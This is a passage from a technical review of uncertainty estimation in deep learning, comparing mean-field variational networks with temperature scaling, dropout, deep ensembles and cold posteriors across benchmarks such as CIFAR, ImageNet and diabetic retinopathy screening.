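The success of the scale-mixture prior fits the same explanation. A weight with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0025 has a KL penalty of 5.5 nats under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1. If half of the prior's probability is instead in a narrow Gaussian that matches the weight's distribution, the penalty is at most 0.7 nats. The network can then switch off surplus weights with little penalty, and the wide half of the prior still allows large weights.

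Blundell and colleagues did not measure calibration in these experiments, so the results concern accuracy only.

### The 2019 comparison under distribution shift

The idea that variational training trades accuracy for better uncertainty estimates comes in large part from Ovadia and colleagues. On MNIST, they tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, and averaged over 300 weight samples for each variational prediction. The variational network was the least accurate on clean digits, and accuracy fell by similar amounts for all methods as the digits became more distorted. Its large lead under heavy distortion therefore came from its probabilities rather than its labels. On notMNIST, a set of images to which no digit label applies, it was less confident than the other methods, most of which labelled the images with high confidence.

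Variational training was harder to apply to CIFAR-10. The ordinary model was a ResNet-20, whose layers are grouped into blocks. Each block has a residual branch, a short stack of layers whose output is added to the block's input. Ovadia and colleagues put weight distributions in only one layer of each branch. They also removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function, learned the prior's standard deviations from the data and carefully tuned the starting values.

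They then tested every method on 80 corrupted versions of the test set (16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths). The table gives the quartiles of the scores over these versions. A lower quartile of 0.250, for example, means the method scored 0.250 or better on a quarter of them. The Brier scores are sums over the ten classes, so they can be as high as 2.

| Method | Brier, lower quartile | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
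|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Dropout, averaged over samples | 0.215 | 0.349 | 0.633 | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Variational network | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.604 | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |

The variational network had a much lower ECE than the ordinary network, but temperature scaling lowered it slightly further at all three quartiles. The variational network's Brier score was slightly worse than the ordinary network's at the lower quartile but clearly better at the upper quartile, where it also beat temperature scaling by 0.066. Because the variational network and temperature scaling had similar ECEs, this gap in Brier score suggests that the variational network separated the classes better on badly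 corrupted images.

The variational network's better results on corrupted images may come from the removal of batch normalisation rather than from its weight distributions. At test time, batch normalisation rescales activations with averages collected from clean training images, and corruption can make those averages wrong. The comparison did not include an ordinary network with the same architectural changes, which would have tested this.

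Ovadia and colleagues struggled to get full variational training working on ImageNet and reported results only for a network with weight distributions in its last layer. Its Brier score was worse than the ordinary network's at every quartile, with a median of 0.766 compared with 0.733. They had similar trouble using LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to classify newsgroup posts. On that task, variational training of the last layer alone produced more confident mistakes than ordinary training. Full variational training has since worked on ImageNet with the IVON optimizer, so the earlier failure there was not inherent to variational training.

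The worst result came from Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertisements labeled by whether the user clicked. Ovadia and colleagues left the variational network out of their plots because it performed poorly. In their appendix, its Brier score is 0.512 and its NLL is 7.48 at all three quartiles, whereas the ordinary network's medians are 0.385 and 0.79. Since users clicked on about a quarter of the advertisements, a network that predicted "no click" with near certainty every time would have a Brier score of about 0.51 and an ECE of about 25%. The reported ECE was 25.4%. The variational network had apparently stopped responding to its inputs and become extremely overconfident, whereas the linear theory predicts excess uncertainty.

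Ensembles of ten networks did best overall, probably because their members reach different solutions. On CIFAR-10 they needed ten forward passes per prediction, while the variational network used 128 samples, although five samples gave most of the benefit. A variational network needs less storage, since it keeps two numbers per weight while an ensemble of ten keeps ten.

Ovadia and colleagues noted that methods ranked differently on MNIST than on their other datasets. MNIST, which gives the clearest example of accuracy falling while uncertainty estimates improve, was therefore the least representative of the datasets.

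### What remains after temperature scaling

Ashukha and colleagues compare log-likelihoods only after temperature scaling, so that the comparison excludes differences that tuning a single parameter would remove. To avoid setting aside training data, they split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on one half and score the other, then swap the halves. They repeat this five times and average the results.

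The tests used convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Before rescaling, variational networks often had better log-likelihoods than ordinary ones. After rescaling, ordinary networks matched them in most cases for two ResNets and a Wide ResNet, but not for VGG, an older design. The correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy across methods rose from above 0.86 to above 0.95. On images like those in the training data, a method that loses accuracy is therefore unlikely to give better probabilities than competing methods once those have been rescaled.

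Ashukha and colleagues compare methods by how many independently trained networks an ensemble would need to reach the same rescaled log-likelihood. For example, if a single network has an NLL of 0.90 and an ensemble of two has 0.80, a variational network with an NLL of 0.85 counts as 1.5 networks, however many weight samples it averages. By this measure, many popular methods that average dozens of samples were equivalent to only a few separate networks. Variational inference and dropout were in the weakest group.

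Averaging predictions over random crops and flips of the test image also performed strongly. It improved variational networks considerably, but only to about the level of a single ordinary network that used the same averaging.

These variational networks were close to ordinary ones by design. Ashukha and colleagues started from fully trained ordinary networks and gave each weight a small initial standard deviation, about 0.007 on the CIFAR datasets. To prevent underfitting, they multiplied the KL penalty, except for the part that acts as ordinary weight decay, by a factor between 0.00001 and 0.001. Variational networks trained from scratch with the full penalty might have differed more from ordinary ones, for better or worse.

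The argument also affects one of the MNIST findings. Ovadia and colleagues judged how often each method was confidently wrong by measuring its accuracy on predictions above a confidence threshold. Ashukha and colleagues point out that a generally less confident method keeps fewer predictions at any given threshold, and these may be the easiest ones. The variational network had the lowest confidence, so this selection could explain part of its apparent advantage. Rejecting the same number of predictions from each method would make the comparison fairer.

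Temperature scaling is less effective under distribution shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it left a gap in Brier score that variational training partly closed. This does not conflict with the result of Ashukha and colleagues, who tested only in-distribution images.

### Adding a variational network to an ordinary one

*Calibration of Deep Probabilistic Models with Decoupled Bayesian Neural Networks* (Maroñas, Paredes and Ramos, 2019) uses variational inference only to correct the confidence of a classifier already trained in the usual way. The method trains a separate mean-field network to convert the classifier's logits into new class probabilities. Each prediction needs one pass through the large classifier and several through the smaller network. The table shows averages over several classifier architectures.

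| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFACE2 (faces) | 2 | 96.19% | 96.20% | 1.33% | 0.55% | 0.37% |
| ADIENCE (faces) | 2 | 94.25% | 94.27% | 4.55% | 0.87% | 0.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.81% | 94.64% | 3.19% | 0.90% | 0.50% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 96.59% | 96.55% | 1.35% | 1.04% | 0.85% |
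| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 76.36% | 74.44% | 11.39% | 3.29% | 2.52% |
| CARS | 196 | 88.79% | 85.34% | 5.81% | 1.80% | 1.59% |
| BIRDS | 200 | 76.27% | 74.32% | 13.22% | 2.41% | 1.88% |

The mean-field network had the lowest ECE on every dataset. Its accuracy hardly changed on datasets with two or ten classes, but fell by 2 to 3.5 points on those with 100 or more. On CARS, its ECE was only 0.21 points lower than with temperature scaling, which doesn't affect accuracy, while its accuracy was 3.45 points lower. Few users would accept that loss of accuracy for such a small improvement in calibration. The study did not compare the methods on NLL or the Brier score, which would have reflected both the extra errors and the better calibration.

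Maroñas and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on a poor approximation to the posterior. Their evidence includes a toy problem with two inputs, four classes and 4,000 training points. HMC reached 85% to 87% accuracy with an ECE of about 5%, while mean-field inference was both less accurate (61% to 81%) and worse calibrated (an ECE of around 20%). Mean-field did badly even with no hidden layers, where the posterior has a single peak, so missing other peaks cannot explain the failure.

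Training noise also affected accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the local reparameterisation trick raised average accuracy from 73.87% to 74.44%. On BIRDS and CARS, accuracy collapsed without the trick, even though the variational objective was still improving.

In another of their tests, weight noise improved accuracy. They fitted a linear classifier to the CIFAR-100 logits in two ways. Ordinary training gave 62.67% accuracy and an ECE of 33.90%, while mean-field inference gave 72.36% and 3.66%. The ordinary version had overfitted badly, since the classifiers that produced its inputs were much more accurate. As in the ResNet-20 experiments without data augmentation, variational training compared most favorably with a baseline that overfits.

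### Referring doubtful scans to a doctor

In medicine, a useful test of uncertainty estimates is whether they pick out the cases that a person should check. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) applies this test to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The classifier has to decide whether a scan shows a case serious enough to threaten sight. Raw accuracy is a poor guide because always answering "no" would be right for about 81% of the main test images.

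The benchmark ranks scans by the model's uncertainty, refers a chosen share to an expert, starting with the most uncertain, and scores the model on the rest. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and 60 of those mistakes are among the 200 most uncertain scans. Referring these 200 leaves 40 mistakes in 800, which raises accuracy from 90% to 95%. If uncertainty were unrelated to mistakes, accuracy would stay at about 90%. Researchers repeat the calculation for every possible referral rate.

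Uncertainty here means the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is highest when the classes are equally likely. Entropy can also measure disagreement between the sampled networks. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a disease, the averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, and the remaining 0.37 comes from their disagreement. If both networks gave 0.5, the total entropy would be the same, but none of it would come from disagreement. Disagreement can't be measured with a single ordinary network, although its prediction can still have high entropy.

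Temperature scaling cannot improve a single network's referrals in this task. With two classes, dividing every logit by the same number does not change how the scans rank by certainty. Any advantage of a variational network over an ordinary one in this test must therefore come from better predictions or a better ranking, which makes the test a good complement to ECE.

The benchmark also includes two realistic distribution shifts. In the first, Band and colleagues trained models on scans with no more than moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. In the second, they trained on 35,126 scans from the EyePACS dataset and tested on scans from India, taken with different equipment and from a different patient population. They searched more than 400 combinations of settings and repeated each evaluation with at least six random seeds, so a badly tuned baseline is less of a concern than in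 most comparisons.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), an earlier version of the benchmark, argued for testing at this scale, warning that relying on the small UCI regression datasets can lead researchers to methods that do not suit large applications. Much of the evidence on mean-field error bars comes from those datasets.

### Medical images and CIFAR-100 in 2026

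Recent results are mixed. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, trained a mean-field variational network to sort chest X-rays into pneumonia, COVID-19 and healthy. It was right on 95% of the test images, but its uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. They measured this with accuracy versus uncertainty (AvU), the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, with a threshold separating certain from uncertain. The variational network scored 0.43, while the same architecture with dropout scored 0.63 and was 93% accurate.

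These figures imply that the variational network was underconfident. Only 5% of its predictions were wrong, so at least 52% of all predictions must have been correct but labelled uncertain. This fits the theory that mean-field inference overstates uncertainty on inputs similar to the training data, although the X-ray experiment did not test that cause directly.

A well-calibrated classifier can still have a low AvU. A classifier that gives every prediction 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but if the threshold counts 85% as uncertain, its AvU is 0.15, because all of its correct answers count against it. Xu and colleagues found that the plain variational network's uncertainty agreed poorly with its mistakes. They did not report its ECE, or any results for an ordinary network or an ensemble, so their study does not show how well calibrated the network was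 or how variational training compares with these main alternatives.

Xu and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards certainty in correct predictions and uncertainty in wrong ones. Accuracy on the X-rays rose from 95% to 97%, and AvU rose from 0.43 to 0.90. On skin lesions, accuracy rose from 81% to 85% and AvU from 0.79 to 0.84. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 80% to 81% and AvU from 0.68 to 0.76. In these experiments, better uncertainty estimates did not require lower accuracy. The X-ray result needs some caution because the three classes came from different image collections, so a network could partly learn to recognise the source, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also used one fixed random seed throughout.

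*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) reports a more direct exception to the usual pattern. On CIFAR-100, a mean-field Wide ResNet that averaged over 20 weight samples was better calibrated and slightly more accurate than an ordinary one. Adding a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss halved the variational network's ECE, but stronger penalties gradually lowered accuracy, so the trade-off in this experiment came from the penalty.

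Sharma and colleagues had found mean-field training 1.65 points less accurate than ordinary training on the same dataset. Their Wide ResNet was much larger than Huang's, which had 2.25 million weights, not counting the variances. A larger network has more weights for the KL penalty to act on, so size could explain the difference, but the training recipes also differed.

### Tuning, architecture and missing results

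Benchmarks probably disagree partly because researchers tuned some methods more thoroughly than others. Blundell and colleagues tried three learning rates for plain SGD. For the scale-mixture prior, they list ranges that allow 324 combinations of learning rate, number of weight samples and prior settings. Their best variational results may be partly due to this wider search, although dropout's similar error rates show that plain SGD was easy to improve on.

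Differences between implementations can be larger than the effect under study. With a Gaussian prior and two layers of 400 units, Blundell and colleagues reported an MNIST error of 1.82%, while Tomczak and colleagues later measured 2.48% for Bayes by Backprop in a network of the same size. That gap is four times the largest difference between the Gaussian-prior and plain SGD networks in Blundell and colleagues' 2015 table. The choice of when to stop training also matters. One of their networks with 1,200 units per layer had an error of 1.24% at the end of training, compared with 1.32% at the stopping point chosen on validation data.

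Advice that works for one architecture may also fail for another. Blundell and colleagues got worse results when they learned the prior's settings during training, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights and then held them there. But Ovadia and colleagues used a learned prior to get their CIFAR-10 network working.

Ovadia and colleagues chose settings by validation log-likelihood, which penalises overconfidence as well as mistakes. For an ordinary network, this can favour settings that limit confidence over settings that give the highest accuracy. Tuning each method for accuracy and then rescaling its confidence might have produced a different ranking.

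Publication bias could push the results in either direction. Researchers who propose a variational method have a reason to make it work well, while those who propose a replacement have less reason to tune plain mean-field training, the baseline they hope to beat. Xu and colleagues' plain variational network was such a baseline. None of these studies measured the size of the bias.

Failed training runs leave another gap in the published results. Ovadia and colleagues report no scores for a full variational network on ImageNet and give its Criteo scores only in an appendix. Averaging over the datasets with published scores would therefore make the method look more reliable than it was.

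## Why deep ensembles usually do better

Deep ensembles have outperformed variational networks in most benchmarks and came closer to the near-exact posterior. Each member is an ordinary network with no weight noise and no KL penalty on its variance, so it avoids the causes of underfitting described earlier. The members also reach different solutions and make different errors, which averaging their predictions partly cancels.

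Ordinary training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that matches the part of the KL penalty that depends on the mean. For the weight in the earlier example, this part accounts for only 0.125 of the 1.93 nats. The other 1.81 nats come from the narrowness of the distribution, which is a penalty that ensemble members avoid. The ensemble therefore averages networks that are as accurate as ordinary training can make them.

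### What averaging adds to the score

Suppose three ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the true class. Their individual NLLs are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.607. The averaged probability is 0.6, and its NLL is 0.511, which is 0.096 lower than the mean. Because the negative logarithm is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the averaged prediction has a lower NLL than the members' mean whenever they assign different probabilities to the true class.

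The gain depends on how much the members disagree. Three samples from one narrow Gaussian might give the true class probabilities of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. Their average is also 0.6, but the gain over the mean individual NLL is only 0.0004. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that for the Brier score, summed over classes, the gain exactly equals the variance of the members' probabilities. If the first example has two classes, the members' mean Brier score is 0.44 and the ensemble's is 0.32, and the difference of 0.12 equals the variance.

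The guarantee compares the ensemble only with its average member, so a single member can still do better. Here, the first member alone would have scored 0.105. The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. In a two-class problem, members that give the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 average to 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong even though two of its three members are right.

Averaging predictions over samples from a variational network brings the same kind of gain, but the variational objective does not measure it. The likelihood term averages the log-probabilities of individual sampled networks, so it penalizes disagreement that makes individual samples worse, even if their averaged prediction is good. Ensemble members, by contrast, disagree without any noise added to their weights.

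Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size on ImageNet.

| Networks | Error rate | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.46% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.10% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.68% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

The diminishing returns follow from algebra. If V is the variance of predictions across all the networks that training might produce, an ensemble of M networks improves the expected Brier score over that of a single network by (1 − 1/M)V. Two networks should therefore achieve 56% of the gain from ten, and five should achieve 89%, close to the measured 55% and 88%.

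This experiment did not include variational inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mainly compared ensembles with dropout, and they left variational inference out of their regression tests because dropout had already outperformed it on those tasks.

### Disagreement within one solution and between solutions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether random starts produce different classifiers. They saved copies of convolutional networks during training on CIFAR-10 and compared their predicted labels. Copies from one run mostly agreed, while networks from different random starts disagreed much more. The weight vectors from different starts were also almost perpendicular, but this is weak evidence that the classifiers differ, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector without changing its predictions.

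They then generated networks around a single trained solution in several ways, such as fitting an independent Gaussian to each weight's recent values during training. The table shows how much five networks from each source disagreed on images of house numbers, which were absent from the CIFAR-10 training data. Disagreement is measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each network's probabilities with the average and is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

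| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with some correlations | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

Fort and colleagues found that networks trained from different initialisations disagreed with each other roughly eleven times as much as networks sampled from the independent Gaussian. However, they fitted that Gaussian to an ordinary training run instead of maximising the variational objective. Bayes by Backprop might learn a wider distribution, so the ratio is only indirect evidence about that method.

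A wider distribution would not necessarily help, because disagreement is useful only if the sampled networks stay accurate. Fort and colleagues worked out two idealised cases, which can be illustrated with a ten-class classifier that has 90% accuracy. If its predicted labels are changed at random until accuracy falls to 85%, the new labels differ from the old ones on about 6% of images. A separate classifier with 85% accuracy and unrelated errors would differ from the original on about 23%. Networks trained from different starts did not reach the upper limit set by the second case, but they combined accuracy and disagreement better than any method of sampling around one solution. Their advantage was larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

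The shape of the loss helps explain why one Gaussian cannot easily cover several solutions. Fort and colleagues found that the loss rises sharply on the straight line between two trained networks, although a curved path of low loss connects them. A Gaussian wide enough to include both networks would probably also produce many bad networks from the region between them.

If the gain comes from diversity, ensembles whose members share most of their weights should gain less. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales the matrix's rows and columns. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs about 1.01 million parameters for five members instead of 5 million. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble closely matched one ordinary network in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs.

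Even an ensemble of fully separate networks does not always help much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that take graphs, such as molecules, as input. On classification tasks, ensembles raised the likelihood of the true labels by less than 1% over a single network, compared with roughly 20% on standard image benchmarks. Calibration sometimes got worse, and using ten members instead of five changed almost nothing.

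### The case for calling ensembles Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one model is right and represents uncertainty about which one, whereas an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) disagreed in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, arguing that members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and fit the same data, so they should converge on one explanation as data accumulate, as a posterior does.

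The main argument is that a Bayesian approximation should aim to compute the averaged prediction accurately, and that representing the posterior faithfully is only a means to that. Once the average includes one network from a region of similar solutions, a second from the same region adds little, while one from a different region can add a lot.

They illustrated this with a small regression problem, using 200 HMC chains as a reference. The deep ensemble's predictions got closer to the reference as the ensemble grew to 50 members. The mean-field predictions stayed about equally far from it regardless of the number of samples, and were again much too confident between clusters of data. Drawing more samples reduces the random error in the average but does not correct errors in the distribution being sampled.

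One weakness of this argument is that it weights ensemble members equally, although nothing ensures that training finds regions in proportion to their posterior probability. Abe and colleagues also found that members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones only because each member was less certain about the shifted images. Among images with the same average individual uncertainty, members disagreed nearly as much on familiar images as on shifted ones. In a separate test with exact Bayesian inference, however, variance remained higher on unfamiliar inputs after a similar adjustment. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples.

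Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, claim an exact rather than approximate connection between deep ensembles and empirical Bayes, which means learning the prior from the data. In their proof, they let the prior be any distribution and maximise the variational objective over both the prior and q.

1. For any q, choosing a prior equal to q reduces the KL penalty to zero, its lowest possible value.
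2. Only the expected log-likelihood remains. It is highest when q puts all its probability on weight settings that maximise the likelihood.
3. All these settings have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule multiplies their prior probabilities by the same constant. After normalisation, the posterior equals the prior.

If every ensemble member maximises the likelihood, a distribution that gives each of the M members probability 1/M meets these conditions. The ensemble's average is then an exact Bayesian average under the learned prior. This would be impossible with an ordinary Gaussian prior, because the KL penalty grows without limit as a weight's distribution shrinks to a point.

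The proof holds only if every member attains exactly the same maximum, which doesn't happen in real training runs. Suppose two members' average training losses differ by only 0.001 nats per image on 50,000 images. Their log-likelihoods then differ by 50 nats, so with equal prior probabilities, the posterior would favour the better member by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is far from the ensemble's equal weighting.

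The theorem also cannot explain why ensembles predict well, because a single network that maximises the likelihood satisfies it as well as five do. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show which of the many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that a prior equal to its own posterior makes Bayesian inference trivial. They suggest that a very flexible prior may be better than a very restrictive one, but say the reason is unclear. Earlier work that held the prior fixed concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless their members are trained together with a term that encourages diversity.

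### Adding weight uncertainty to each member

If ensembles cover several solutions and a Gaussian describes the region around one, combining them should help. Wilson and Izmailov tried this with MultiSWAG, which fits a SWAG Gaussian around each ensemble member and draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a substantially better NLL than a deep ensemble with the same training time.

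Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of dataset and architecture, covering images, text and molecules, and formed random ensembles of up to 20. Their main tests added weight uncertainty with SWAG or with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the last layer's weights using the curvature of the loss. One version of the Laplace method reshaped this Gaussian into a more flexible distribution. The appendices cover dropout and IVON, the only method in the paper that trains the whole network variationally. They did not test Bayes by Backprop.

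The table gives their CIFAR-100 results. "Plain" means an ordinary network or a deep ensemble of them.

| Networks | NLL, plain | NLL, SWAG | NLL, Laplace | NLL, IVON | ECE, plain | ECE, SWAG | ECE, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.953 | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.865 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.814 | 3.4% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
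| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.785 | 4.9% | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Weight uncertainty clearly helped a single network, but once ensembles had five members, the plain ensemble had the best NLL. Most other settings showed the same pattern. The exceptions included dropout, which still helped large ensembles on the text and molecule datasets, perhaps because it regularised the networks better. The standard errors are tiny, but they understate the variation between independently trained ensembles, because any two ensembles of 20 drawn from the same 30 networks share at least ten members.

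The most likely explanation is underconfidence. Jordahn and colleagues tuned the SWAG and Laplace methods to give each network good probabilities on its own. Averaging the networks lowers confidence, which helps if they are overconfident but makes the ensemble underconfident if they are already well calibrated. The ECE figures fit this explanation. Shrinking the Gaussians improved the ensembles in nearly all the cases they tested. With SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat both the full width and the plain ensemble, so some weight uncertainty can still be useful.

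Tuning the members together might therefore change the ranking. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) examines joint tuning of weight decay, temperature scaling and early stopping, and notes that the best settings for one network need not be the best for an ensemble. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that the apparent lead of plain ensembles over other methods narrows once each member is properly calibrated.

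Weight uncertainty slightly improved the detection of inputs from other datasets. Jordahn and colleagues measured detection by how often a model was more uncertain about a random unfamiliar input than about a random familiar one. The improvement usually came with a worse NLL on ordinary test data. A user who mainly needs to catch unfamiliar inputs might accept the worse NLL, though the gain in detection was very small for ensembles of ten or more.

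The IVON results are a weaker test of variational training. IVON did well on CIFAR-100 and with the smaller CIFAR-10 network, but a single IVON network was only 65.5% accurate on the text dataset, compared with 81.8% for an ordinary one, and its training failed to converge on the molecule data. Jordahn and colleagues mostly used recommended settings and suspect that more tuning would have helped.

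### A larger network instead of several

Abe and colleagues question whether ensembles offer anything that a larger single network could not. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. The ensemble and the wide network had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their gains on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new images.

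They also checked whether ensembles are unusually robust to distribution shift. Across 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, performance on the original test set closely predicted performance on shifted images. Ensembles did better under shift than their members, but no better than this trend predicts for a single network that does equally well on the original test set.

This objection accepts that ensembles do well, but suggests that their better uncertainty estimates come mostly from being better predictors overall. A variational network the size of one member is therefore at a disadvantage against five such members, even if its weight distribution has no faults. However, Abe and colleagues matched models by performance rather than computation, and they acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

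### Comparisons at equal cost

Which method needs fewer resources depends on whether one counts training, storage or prediction. For a network with P weights, the main requirements are as follows.

| Method | Numbers stored | Training runs | Network passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | P | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble of M | M × P | M | M |
| Mean-field network, S samples | 2 × P | 1, often slower | S |
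| Variational mean | P | 1, often slower | 1 |

A mean-field network that averages 20 samples needs four times as much computation per prediction as an ensemble of five networks. For a classifier in heavy use, the ensemble could use less computation overall despite its five training runs. Ensemble members can also train in parallel.

Comparing equal numbers of networks also ignores differences in training. Jordahn and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 networks for up to 100 passes through the data and then ran SWAG for another 100, so one SWAG network took about as much training as two ordinary ones. With roughly equal training, one SWAG network had an NLL of 0.960 against 0.885 for two ordinary networks, and five SWAG networks had 0.802 against 0.770 for ten ordinary ones. SWAG also needed 200 weight samples per prediction and a search over learning rates, which these figures leave out.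 The last-layer Laplace approximation takes much less extra training, so its improvement from 1.022 to 0.997 is more relevant to someone who can train only one network.

The newest comparison between ensembles and larger single models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026), matched them first by total parameters on the same data and then by total training computation. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the single model, although the gap generally narrowed. This supports Abe and colleagues' doubts about whether ensembles are necessary, and adds the resource matching that their experiments lacked.

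The answer can change when data are scarce but computation is plentiful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimated the lowest loss attainable on a fixed amount of text and found it significantly lower for ensembles than for ever larger single models. A student model an eighth of the ensemble's size, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit, so most of the gain can be had without running the whole ensemble for each prediction. Image classifiers trained for many passes over 50,000 pictures may resemble this case more than the first. However, both studies measured language-model loss, and a fair test for classifiers would also have to include a larger variational network with the same budget.

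## Experiments that change the temperature or the prior

An experiment that changes only the weight of the prior, and keeps the network, data and inference method the same, is a cleaner test than a benchmark. If accuracy rises as that weight falls, the prior or the KL penalty was reducing accuracy. If calibration gets worse at the same time, accuracy and calibration conflict in that setting.

### A multiplier on the KL penalty

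The usual way to weaken the prior is to multiply the KL penalty by a number λ, so that training maximises

E_q( log P(D | w) ) − λ KL(q ‖ prior)

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary variational objective. With λ = 0.1 the penalty counts a tenth as much, and the best weight distribution is the same as under the ordinary objective with ten copies of every example in the dataset. With λ = 0 nothing favours a wide distribution, so the objective is highest when q puts all its probability on weights that maximise the likelihood, which amounts to ordinary training without weight decay.

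Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, proved that this objective fits q to a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/λ and the prior is left alone. A cold posterior raises both to the power 1/T. In variational form, T then multiplies only the part of the penalty that rewards width:

E_q( log P(D | w) + log P(w) ) − T E_q( log q(w | θ) )

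The pull of the prior on the means keeps its full strength, so T = 0 gives ordinary training with weight decay.

Tempering and cooling give unimportant weights different variances. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and the earlier curvature approximation, the best variance for a weight is λ/(h + λ) under tempering and T/(h + 1) under cooling, where h is again the curvature of the loss for that weight.

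| Objective | Standard deviation, important weight (h = 99) | Standard deviation, idle weight (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Tempered, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Cold, T = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Tempering leaves weights that the data don't constrain as noisy as they are under the prior, while cooling reduces the noise in all the weights. With a Gaussian prior, this distinction is partly notational, because a cold posterior is the same as a tempered one whose prior variance has been multiplied by the temperature T.

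### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues tested the effect of temperature with a sampler instead of variational inference. Their method resembles gradient descent with momentum, but it adds random noise at every step, and T controls how much. They ran it on a ResNet-20 for 1,500 passes through CIFAR-10, saved a network every 50 passes after the first 150, and averaged the predictions of the 27 saved networks. They also used a network with convolutional and LSTM layers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

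At T = 1, the averaged predictions on CIFAR-10 were worse than those of one ordinary network, which was 92.22% accurate. Accuracy and NLL both improved once T fell below 0.1, and the average still beat the ordinary network at T = 0.0001. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues show the size of these gains only in graphs. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) measured about 89% accuracy at T = 1 with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, roughly five points below a cold posterior.

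Lowering the temperature below T = 1 improved the network's accuracy, Brier score and ECE, so there was no trade-off here between accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates.

Wenzel and colleagues then tried to rule out a fault in their sampler. They estimated that with unlimited samples at T = 1, the NLL on CIFAR-10 would fall to 0.341, still worse than at lower temperatures. Changing the minibatch size made little difference. On small networks with data generated from the prior, their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both gave the best predictions at T = 1, as Bayesian theory requires.

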